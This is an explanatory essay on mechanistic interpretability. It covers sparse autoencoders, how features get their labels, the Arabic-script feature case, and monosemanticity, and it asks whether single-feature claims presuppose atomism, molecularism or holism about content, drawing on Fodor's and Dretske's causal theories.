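# Do interpretability findings about single features assume that concepts can be separated?

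## Features, their labels and three accounts of content

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains how trained neural networks work by examining their internal computations. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not specify the concepts it will use, so researchers have to look for those concepts after training. A typical finding is that one neuron, or one direction in the network's internal space, encodes a particular concept, such as the colour red or text in Arabic script. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models.

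Each such finding pairs an item inside the network with a meaning. Language pairs words with meanings in a similar way, and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether a word can have its meaning on its own or only through its relations to other words. Their answers fall into three groups, atomism, molecularism and holism, and each leads to a different reading of the claim that a single feature encodes a single concept.

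### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. Just as two numbers mark a point on a flat map and three mark a point in a room, a list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. In many layers, each number in the list is the output of one neuron.

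A direction is a line through this space, and an activation can lie along it to a greater or lesser degree. To measure the degree, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This equals the activation's length, so the activation lies entirely along that direction. The activation (4, −3) gives 0, so no part of it does. Each neuron also has a direction, such as (1, 0) for the first neuron, which gives the first number in the activation. Most directions, however, combine many neurons.

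Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Under the hypothesis, an activation's component along a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation or subtracting it influences the model's behaviour to match. The strong version holds that directions are the best representation for every concept, and the weak version holds only that they work for some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and a good number of counterexamples to the strong one, including representations that spread over several interacting dimensions. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

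### Why researchers moved on from single neurons

Early work looked for concepts in individual neurons. Ideally, a neuron for "blue" would have a high output whenever the current word is "blue" and an output near zero otherwise, and researchers could raise or lower that output to shift the model towards or away from talk of blue things. Such a neuron is called monosemantic because it carries a single meaning.

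Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave two examples. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model they trained, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). An observer who knows only that this neuron is active can infer very little about the text.

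The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, developed the idea in small artificial networks. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions have to overlap slightly.

Three features can share a two-dimensional plane if their directions are arrows spaced 120 degrees apart, but they interfere with one another. If feature A alone is present at strength 1, a reading along A's arrow gives 1 and readings along the arrows of B and C give −0.5, which a network can discard by setting negative readings to zero. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same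 as if none were present. The scheme therefore works only while few features are present at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, makes the same point about real networks, where most features are absent from any given input, so most of the possible interference never occurs. High-dimensional spaces also contain very large numbers of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the interference between any two can be far smaller than in the plane.

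Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues worked out a case in which a neuron acquires two meanings without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and processes four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A but has to guess among three tokens for the other kinds, for an average penalty of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the penalty, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

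Polysemantic neurons, whatever their cause, gave researchers a reason to look for meaningful directions that do not correspond to any single neuron. These are hard to find because a space of several hundred dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and nothing marks out the meaningful ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Bricken and colleagues began from the assumption that each activation is approximately a sum of a few directions, each taken in some amount:

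x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, the d's are directions of length 1, and the f's are strengths that vary with the input. Only x is known. With more directions than neurons, infinitely many combinations add up to the same x, so the problem has a usable answer only if we also assume that nearly all the strengths are zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that searches for such an answer. Two papers established its use on language models in the autumn of 2023, one by Bricken and colleagues and the other by Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). Bricken and colleagues ran text through a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and recorded the neurons' outputs for 8 billion tokens. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on these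 outputs and studied one with 4,096 directions most closely.

Training repeats the same steps over and over. The SAE takes in a recorded activation x. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, as a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, with negative results set to zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results up to form a reconstruction, x̂:

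x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of the table of weights W_dec are the directions d₁ to dₘ. A loss then scores the attempt, and the training procedure nudges all the weights of the SAE a little way towards a lower loss before the next batch of activations comes in. The language model itself does not change. In its original form the loss has two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every unit of feature strength.

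The activation (3, 4) shows how the two parts of the loss work together. Suppose that the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone, with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the loss is lower with the single direction. Over billions of activations, the penalty also shapes the dictionary itself, because the loss is lower when single directions account for common patterns on their own.

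The SAE could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths proportionally smaller, so the directions must have length 1. The penalty also pulls every strength below its proper value. In the example, the loss is lowest at a strength of 5 − λ/2, not at 5. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150, and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the original design mainly as a baseline.

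The SAE's loss has no term for meaning. It favors directions that reconstruct activations using few active features, so any link between such a direction and a human concept is a separate finding. The original loss also doesn't depend on what the language model goes on to do with its activations. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use a feature's effect on the model's outputs as an independent check on their interpretation of the feature.

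### How a feature gets its label

A trained SAE produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. Each needs a label, and the usual evidence for it is the text that activates the feature most strongly. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most automated methods give these passages to a language model, which writes the description.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes one such procedure, for features from a variant of the SAE that covers several layers or models. To label a feature, the researchers showed GPT-4o ten tokens on which the feature was most active and fifteen on which it was inactive, each with five tokens of context on either side. They asked for a concise description of the main pattern and told the model it could ignore uninformative examples. A label written this way summarises the feature's strongest activations but gives little information about weak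 ones, because the researchers did not show the model any.

Other methods start from the words that a feature makes more likely. One multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that turn activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. In an example from *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), these are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", so the label might be "breakfast". The review warns that this evidence is only correlational, because the method changes nothing in the model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, includes a method that intervenes on the model. It fixes the feature at a high strength while the model processes random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

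The most thoroughly documented label from the early work is "Arabic script", which Bricken and colleagues gave to feature 3,450 in their dictionary of 4,096. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The tokens that the feature promoted most were Arabic characters and the fragments from which the model assembles them. When the researchers set the feature to zero during a computation, the model became worse at predicting text in Arabic script.

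The fit was good but incomplete. The feature did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another feature specific to Arabic script did. Bricken and colleagues chose this case partly because a script, unlike a topic such as fantasy games, is easy to check by computer.

A label is thus a hypothesis about a feature, and some labels have been tested much more than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Support is moderate if the label predicts where the feature will and will not be active in unseen text. It is stronger if the label also passes tests on deliberately difficult near-misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

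### Vehicle and content

When the printed word "salt" represents the substance, the ink marks are the vehicle, the physical item that does the representing, and the substance is the content, what the vehicle represents. Either can change while the other stays the same. In a French cookbook, a different word, "sel", represents the same substance. In a chemistry textbook, "salt" can represent a whole class of compounds that includes table salt.

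In a neural network, the vehicle is a neuron, a direction or some other item that researchers can measure and alter. The content is whatever that item represents, and the label is someone's written description of the content. A mistaken label changes neither the vehicle nor the content, just as a wrong dictionary entry does not change what English speakers mean by "salt".

Interpretability research uses the word "feature" both for vehicles, the parts of a network that represent something, and for contents, the things they represent. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams traces this double use through two influential papers. A 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues states that "features are connected by weights", which can be true only of things inside the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes neurons that respond to a feature, such as the colour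 red or a dog's snout, and here the feature is something in the picture. Both papers sometimes slip into the other usage. A neuron that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars is one feature in the vehicle sense but responds to two in the content sense.

Recent papers use "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input and calls the direction that encodes the pattern a "feature vector". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), even researchers who use "feature" for a vehicle may mean neurons, directions or the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task), and this variety reflects real disagreement about the right level of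 analysis. Using "feature" for the vehicle and "content" for what it represents removes the ambiguity between the two without taking a side in that disagreement.

The distinction also separates two lines of research. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that asking which contents a model represents is different from asking which of its parts carry them. Both questions rest on the problem that philosophers call the theory of content, which is to explain what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

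Feature 3,450 raises the same problem. It is active on Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, which counts against "the Arabic language" as its content. The model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature is then typically active only on the last one, so "Arabic script" and "the last token of a character from a certain Unicode block" would fit nearly the same activations. More data might narrow the choice, but a theory of content would have to specify which facts decide it.

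### Atomism, molecularism and holism

One part of that theory concerns whether other vehicles and their contents are among the facts that decide a vehicle's content. The three positions on this come from debates about what gives a word or belief its meaning. The philosopher Ned Block, in his encyclopedia entry *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, separates those debates from the linguist's study of how word meanings combine into sentence meanings.

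Atomism is the view that a unit can have its content whatever other units represent, and even if there are no others. The height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for the temperature whether or not a barometer hangs beside it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, accepted that there could be a mind with only one belief.

Molecularism is the view that a unit's content depends on its relations to a small, definite group of others. *Meaning Holism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which the meaning of "kill" depends on the meanings of "cause" and "die". Changing the meaning of "die" would then change the meaning of "kill", but changing the meaning of "squirrel" would not.

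Holism is the view that a unit's content depends on its relations to all or most of the other units in the system. The same entry gives the example of a chain of inferences from "squirrel" to "animal", from "animal" to "koala" and from "koala" to "Australia". If such links help to determine meaning, changing the meaning of any one word changes the meanings of all the others.

When applied to a dictionary of 4,096 features, the three accounts differ over what a researcher would have to know to say what feature 3,450 represents. An atomist would require only facts about that feature and its relation to the world. A molecularist would add facts about a few particular neighbours, and a holist would add facts about most of the other 4,095 features.

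Holism also has a second definition that is easy to confuse with the usual one. Fodor and Ernest Lepore, two critics of holism, called a property holistic if nothing can have it unless many things do. On that definition, a holist about meaning must deny that a language could have only one word. As the *Notes to Meaning Holism* explain, a holist in the usual sense could accept a one-word language and still hold that, in any language with many words, their meanings depend on one another.

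## What a claim about one feature assumes

Atomism, molecularism and holism are accounts of content, and many reports about features make no claim about content. A researcher who writes that feature 3,450 "encodes" Arabic script may mean only that the feature tends to be active on Arabic text, which is compatible with all three accounts. The researcher may also mean that this feature, and nothing else in the model, stands for the script. How much the report assumes depends on which meaning the researcher intended.

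### Six readings of "this feature encodes C"

The sentence has at least six readings, which run from weak to strong:

| Reading | What it requires of the vehicle | What it requires of the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It responds to C | Its strength tends to rise when C is in the input | Nothing, since C only describes the input |
| One can read C off it | Its strength differs enough between inputs with C and inputs without C to tell them apart | Nothing, since it may carry information about much else too |
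| Changing it changes behaviour about C | The model's later computation depends on it | Nothing, since C only describes the output |
| It represents C | The model uses it to stand for C | It has a content, which is C and not some rival |
| It alone represents C | No other unit shares the work | No other unit or group of units has C as its content |
| It would represent C whatever else the model represented | It could keep its link to C while the rest of the model changed | Its content does not depend on any other content |

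A stronger reading does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, adding a direction by hand might change what a model writes about C, even if the direction is inactive on most ordinary text about C.

A feature that is active on every kind of text responds to Arabic script, but nobody could use it to tell Arabic from English. To test whether they can read a property off an activation, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with an old idea in philosophy, that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have taken good probe results as evidence of a representation's quality, how readable its information is, and how easily it can be extracted, and some of these conclusions are better supported than others.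 None of them implies that the model uses the information.

Interventions address that gap, and Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature already requires a causal effect. But Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that to steer a model noticeably, researchers have to push a feature beyond its usual range, and that the model then often produces nonsense. He still takes successful steering as a sign that the feature has a causal role.

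To say that a feature "represents" something is to make a claim about its content. Williams and colleagues define a representation as a part of a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A representation can also be wrong, whereas information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense must be true. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. In a 2023 paper, Harding turned these ideas into criteria for language models: a pattern of activations represents a property for a given task if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the last criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.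 It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general.

Error matters here because what counts as an error depends on which content the feature has. Suppose that feature 3,450 were active on a Hebrew letter. The same activation would be an error if the feature's content were "Arabic script", but correct if it were "script written from right to left".

Only the last reading in the table is atomism, and the published evidence on feature 3,450 does not establish it. Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero but left all the others in place, so their results show what the feature does when the others are present.

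### Do concepts sit in single units?

Much of the early enthusiasm for interpretability rested on the idea that a single unit represents a single concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examined the evidence for this and found it weak. He accepts that networks perform well and probably learn some human concepts, along with some that humans do not use, but he doubts that they store the human concepts in individual units.

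He defines a part of a model as representing a concept if it is active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. This definition combines two of the weaker readings, response and effect on behaviour, and he finds that single units do poorly on both.

For the first condition, the most systematic evidence came from network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers. People mark the regions of images where they see a concept, and researchers compare these with the regions where a unit is most active. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a person marks 100 pixels and the unit is active on 100, an overlap of 46 pixels scores about 0.3, the best score among the examples that Bau and colleagues show. An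 overlap of 8 pixels scores just over 0.04, which was enough for them to match the unit to the concept. Even with this low threshold, only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the most interpretable network they examined, matched any concept. About a quarter of the concepts matched at least one unit, and as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

For the second condition, a follow-up study removed units and measured the damage. Performance on the affected class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the network's recognition of airplanes. The averages don't support this inference, because if all 37 units carry the same concept, each would be dispensable while the others remain, but removing the whole group could still do serious harm. The small effects are much stronger evidence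 against the claim that one unit alone represents airplanes than against the claim that it represents them along with others.

Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training loss to control how strongly individual units prefer particular classes. Discouraging these preferences could improve performance, and enforcing them made it worse. A network therefore does not need a unit for each class to classify well.

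All this concerns neurons and similar units in image classifiers, and SAE directions might do better. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, tested these directions against HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe concepts using fine-grained units of meaning called sememes. For each sememe, they looked for the single direction whose active entries best matched the entries that carry the sememe, then for the best-matching combination of directions across layers. A single direction matched perfectly for only about 1% of sememes. In all three language models tested, most sememes took more than six directions.

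The search for combinations looked for the highest score, so it was likely to find some improvement over single directions in any case. Hu and colleagues checked one version of this worry and found that scores did not rise with the number of layers a combination spanned. The result also depends on HowNet's divisions, and some of its annotations were missing or doubtful. Even so, the claim that "it alone represents C" looks false for most of the concepts tested.

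These findings concern the vehicles that carry content, and they barely affect the dispute over content itself. Freiesleben mentions the possibility that networks store concepts "holistically", meaning across many units. Holism about content is the different view that what a concept means depends on its relations to other concepts. The written word "salt" spreads over four letters, yet an atomist can still hold that its content is independent of other words. In a traffic light, a single lamp means "stop", but only as part of a system with other signals. The philosopher Henry Jackman makes a similar point about language, where one can combine atomism at one level with holism at another.

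### Parts of an activation and parts of a meaning

An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so the features are parts of the activation. But even if the activation stands for the meaning of a word in its context, the features' contents may not be parts of that meaning.

Grindrod rejects the inference with an analogy. If one printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten equal columns, many of the strips would be identical and could be recombined to rebuild many different words. Words that share a strip really do have something in common, but it comes from the font, the layout and the positions of the cuts. If the sheets for "bat" and "hat" share a strip with part of the letter "t", one can't conclude anything about bats or hats from it. In the same way, one can rebuild an activation from a set of directions without having found any parts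 of its meaning.

The analogy shows that reconstruction is not enough to establish that features are basic constituents of meaning. It doesn't show that features are like strips in other respects. Grindrod grants that they differ in an important way, since many features have an interpretation, which suggests that they might be such constituents. The case for that has to rest on the interpretations, so he examined some of them.

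One of Grindrod's examples is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator finds himself growing grim. Only four features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contribute noticeably at this word. Their labels are, roughly, "grow" and its forms, words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and physical verbs that concern the human body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they do not break the meaning of "grow" into simpler meanings. The first feature supplies nearly all of that meaning, and the others add grammar and context. Grindrod chose this word because so few features were active, which ought to favour the idea that features are parts of meanings. Other words usually have more active features, and some of those are hard to interpret as part of a word's meaning.

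### What makes a unit monosemantic

A monosemantic unit represents only one concept, but other units may represent that concept too. For example, each of ResNet's 37 airplane units could be monosemantic.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (ICML 2026) distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour, it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, and researchers cannot split it into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from automated scoring, which measures how well a feature's description predicts its activity. If the description can be any length, a feature that encodes five unrelated concepts can score as well as a feature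 that encodes one, because the description can list all five.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes three kinds of criteria for monosemanticity. Some provide inconclusive evidence of it, and others pick out properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two are constitutive, meaning that monosemanticity consists in meeting them. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

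Neither condition refers to what the unit represents, so researchers can apply both without a theory of content. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). A program that repeats a step several times may use a single variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a clear causal role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A unit like this could meet both conditions, and it would still be an open question whether it represents anything outside the model.

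The conditions do require a decision about what counts as one variable. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) shows how much can depend on this. It scores a neuron by dividing its response to the feature (here, something in the input) that activates it most by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that responds with strength 6 to A, 2 to B and 0 to C scores 6/8, or 0.75, and one that responds only to A scores 1. In a toy model, the researchers draw up the list of features themselves. If they had listed A and B as one item, the first neuron would also have scored 1. A language model comes with no such list, and Smith doubts that the world supplies one, since "dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a forum post, argues more generally that causal methods presuppose well-defined and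 causally separable variables, which researchers have to choose before they can apply the methods.

Causal separability is a property of vehicles, the internal variables that carry content. If variables are causally separable, a researcher can change one while holding the others fixed, but their contents may still depend on one another. If a unit's causal role determines its content, then that content depends on the unit's relations to other variables, which is a step towards molecularism or holism. A unit can therefore have a single meaning that still depends on other variables.

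Hu and colleagues add a condition that is relational even for vehicles. Let K be the largest number of directions that are active at once, and μ the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, on a measure adapted to the model's activations. If

μ < 1/(2K − 1),

then no two different combinations of up to K directions produce the same activation. With K = 2 the overlap must stay below 1/3, and with K = 50 it must stay below 1/99. The three arrows at 120 degrees fail for K = 2. If strengths can be negative, A and B at strength 1 add up to exactly the same activation as C at strength −1, so an observer could not tell which had occurred.

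Hu and colleagues consider this kind of distinguishability necessary for monosemanticity but not sufficient, because a perfectly distinct unit may encode a distinction that matches no human category. In their experiments, distinguishability and monosemanticity were fairly well correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design. Whether a direction counts as distinguishable depends on which other directions the dictionary contains, so a unit's monosemanticity depends on its neighbours, though only on their geometry.

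### The argument that such claims presuppose separable content

Grindrod and Smith both suspect that standard SAE practice carries an assumption about content that few researchers would state outright. One can set out the suspicion as an argument:

1. The claim that a feature represents C is true only if the feature means C and not some near rival.
2. There is a definite fact about this only if the feature's content is independent of the system's other contents.
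3. The usual tests examine the feature by itself.

If all this is right, anyone who accepts such a claim on the strength of such tests assumes that content is separable.

The weaker readings do not require ruling out closely related concepts. If a feature responds to both Arabic script and a certain block of Unicode characters, it is still true that it responds to Arabic script. Saying that a feature "represents" Arabic script does require ruling out such alternatives, and common methods often fail to do so. Freiesleben describes a technique in which researchers train a classifier to separate images that contain a concept from images that do not, then take the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the images, the direction for "basketball" may actually be a direction for "orange". Williams and colleagues report that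 Harding found a similar fault in a method that removes a property from activations by repeated projection, which cannot distinguish the intended content from confounding content. A researcher could weaken the requirement by treating labels as approximate, so that "Arabic script" means "Arabic script or something close to it". The premise would then require less definiteness.

The link between definiteness and independence is the weakest part of the argument, because many definite facts depend on a whole system. The median of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12 is definitely 7, but it depends on all five numbers. Raising the 2 to 8 would change the median to 8, although many other changes, such as raising the 12 to 40, would leave it at 7. *Notes to Meaning Holism* makes the corresponding point about content. What someone means may be a function of all of their beliefs, and yet different sets of beliefs may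 yield the same meaning. Grindrod's own account of word meaning, as a word's position in a network of similarities to other words, would also make a word's content definite but dependent on other words.

A's content can depend on B's, and B's on A's, without leaving either unsettled. A defender of the premise might object that this is circular, but simultaneous equations show that it is possible. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 2 fixes a value alone, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. The objection has some force in a case like x + y = 10 and xy = 24, where the numbers must be 6 and 4 but nothing decides which is x and which is y. A network of relations could likewise leave two features interchangeable, and something outside the network, such as the inputs that activate each feature, would have to determine which is which. So a holist cannot assume that every feature has a definite content.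 That has to come from the details of the network, and the premise is false because those details may be enough.

Relations to other features can make a feature's content more definite. The evidence on feature 3,450 alone barely indicates whether it represents the script or a block of Unicode characters. If a feature with the same activity in a larger model regularly helped to activate other features for Arab cities and Arabic names, that would favour the script. An atomist would exclude this kind of fact from what determines content.

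The premise about testing is largely true of labelling. Researchers often judge a feature from a dashboard, a page that collects the texts on which the feature is most active and the tokens it promotes. Grindrod thinks that fixing a set number of directions and labelling each one produces a flat dictionary, with little information about how the entries relate, and he takes this to suggest atomism. Smith objects that judging a feature from a dashboard treats its meaning as the same everywhere, when the meaning may lie in how the network uses the feature in a particular computation. In small Pythia models, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural as the model processed relative clauses. Many of their dashboards suggested something more specific, because the features were most active in narrower cases.

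Causal tests fit the premise less well. Steering or removing a feature changes the output only through the rest of the network, so the result reflects the feature's relations to other parts of it.

A researcher can also test a feature on its own without assuming that its content is independent of other features. Anyone can learn what a banknote is worth by reading the number on it, even though its worth depends on a whole monetary system. This works because the system is stable and the number is a reliable guide to the note's place in it. A holist can trust a feature's dashboard for the same reason, provided that the feature plays much the same part in the network across the relevant texts. Smith's noun features may not meet this condition. The usual practice therefore assumes that a feature's content is definite and fairly stable, and atomism is only one of several ways that could be true.

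### Are labels translations?

People and models write feature labels in English, which brings in a second system of meanings. Holism may also apply to English words. If the meaning of "Arabic" depends on its links to "alphabet", "Morocco" and "Qur'an", the label "Arabic script" has connections that a feature in a small language model may lack.

Whether labelling a feature is a kind of translation depends on what the label is for. The label "active on the last token of Arabic characters" describes when a feature fires. It doesn't need to have the same content as the feature, just as an English sentence can describe a bird's alarm call without having the same content as the call. Labels for the three weakest readings are all descriptions of this kind. A label meant to state what the feature *represents* does need to match its content, so attaching one resembles translating a word.

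The three accounts set different standards for judging a label. For an atomist, the label is right if the English phrase and the feature stand for the same thing. A molecularist would also check a few particular relations. Block gives "try to catch" as a molecularist's account of "chase", so a feature labeled "chase" should have suitable links to features for trying and catching. A holist would compare the feature's place among the model's other features with the phrase's place in English. An exact match would be unlikely, so most labels would be better or worse approximations.

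The English words used to label features can also be ambiguous. Smith asks, "Are there any monosemantic words in English?" The label "bank" could fit a feature for rivers, a feature for money or one that does not separate the two. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Gouki, Furuta and colleagues (2025) note that it is not obvious whether a learned feature can distinguish a word's senses, and they propose SAE evaluations that take such words into account.

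Some features may also have no English equivalent. Freiesleben discusses evidence that image classifiers rely on textures that reliably indicate an object, such as a sweater, but that people do not use to recognise it. A label such as "sweater texture" would indicate where the feature is useful but not its content. He also reports Boge's (2023) argument that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which play a concept's role in inference in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. An English label for a proxy could be a mistranslation even if it accurately predicted the feature's behaviour in those contexts.

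## The view that each feature has its content on its own

An atomist has to explain how feature 3,450 could come to stand for Arabic script independently of other features. The most detailed account comes from philosophers who wanted to explain how a thought can be about dogs. On their account, a unit in the head means *dog* because dogs cause it to become active.

### Content from causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces causal theories with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, so resemblance cannot make it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of her because she played the right causal role in producing it.

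Fred Dretske built a theory on this idea in 1981, and Fodor later adopted a version of it. Jacob (2020) states the central condition in *Coping with informational atomism*: a symbol carries information about a property if and only if it is a natural law that instances of the property cause the symbol to occur. Requiring a law excludes coincidences. If every Arabic text in a sample happened to be about football, feature 3,450 would track football in that sample, but no law would connect the two, because Arabic text about cooking would also activate the feature.

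Trained networks suit this theory better than brains do. The weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can feed in any text and compute whether the feature would be active. Claims about what would activate a person's neurons are mostly guesswork.

If a symbol's content depends only on its link to what it represents, atomism follows. Bilgrami, a critic of Fodor, explains in *Reference and Naturalism* (1998) that this is because one can describe the link between horses and the symbol for horses without mentioning any other symbol. In Jacob's example, someone has the concept of an elm if their brain responds to elms in a lawful way, and the concepts of a tree or a root contribute nothing to the content of the elm concept.

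A late-layer feature's activation is computed from earlier layers, so its link to Arabic text may depend on many other features. Fodor answered a similar worry about people who cannot tell an elm from a beech without asking a botanist. He argued that botanists help keep such a person's thoughts connected to elms, as telescopes do for thoughts about stars, but neither is part of what "elm" or "star" means. An atomist can likewise treat the earlier features as mechanisms that maintain the link, and only has to deny that their *contents* help determine the content of the later feature.

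Fodor also had a positive reason for wanting atomism to be true. According to Jacob, he thought that if the content of a belief depended on all of a person's other beliefs, two people could share one belief only if they shared them all. Psychological laws about what people with a given belief tend to do would then apply to almost nobody. Interpretability researchers have a similar motive. If no two models had a feature whose content was Arabic script, a finding about how one model uses such a feature would be hard to generalise.

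### Near misses and the disjunction problem

Foxes in poor light cause thoughts of dogs too. We want to say that the thought means *dog* and that the person has made a mistake. But a causal theorist has to explain why the thought doesn't mean *dog or fox*, which would make the person right. The same problem arises with anything else that triggers the thought, because it can be added to the meaning with another "or". Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem.

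Feature 3,450 has the same problem. About 19% of the tokens on which it was active were not in Arabic script. Those activations are errors or noise if the feature's content is "Arabic script", but correct if its content is "Arabic script or one of these other things", and the record of activations is the same in both cases.

One response is to count only what happens under normal conditions, such as good light. For a feature, one might count only strong activations, since 98% of the tokens that activated feature 3,450 above a strength of 5 were in Arabic script. But this requires a reason to prefer strong activations that does not already assume what the feature means. A critic could say that the feature means one thing when strongly active and something broader when weakly active, just as Fodor objected that a symbol might mean *dog* in good light and *dog or fox* in bad light.

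Another response appeals to functions. Dretske suggested that a unit acquires the function of responding to dogs while the creature learns, so responding to a fox later is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends, but this is not a problem for a network whose training stops at a known step. His other objection is harder to avoid. A fox encountered during learning would also have triggered the unit, so the creature may just as well have learned *dog or fox*. Appealing to what training rewards does not help either, because a unit that tracked a block of Unicode characters might have improved the model's predictions about as much as one that tracked the script.

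Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, was to rank the causes. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause them even if foxes did not. He called this asymmetric dependence. A unit means C if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Cs cause the unit to be active.
2. If anything else causes it to be active, that link depends on the link from C, and the link from C does not depend on it in the same way.
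3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from C would break the others at once.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food. Salivation does not mean food, and we should not conclude that it does just because the dog responded to food before it responded to the bell.

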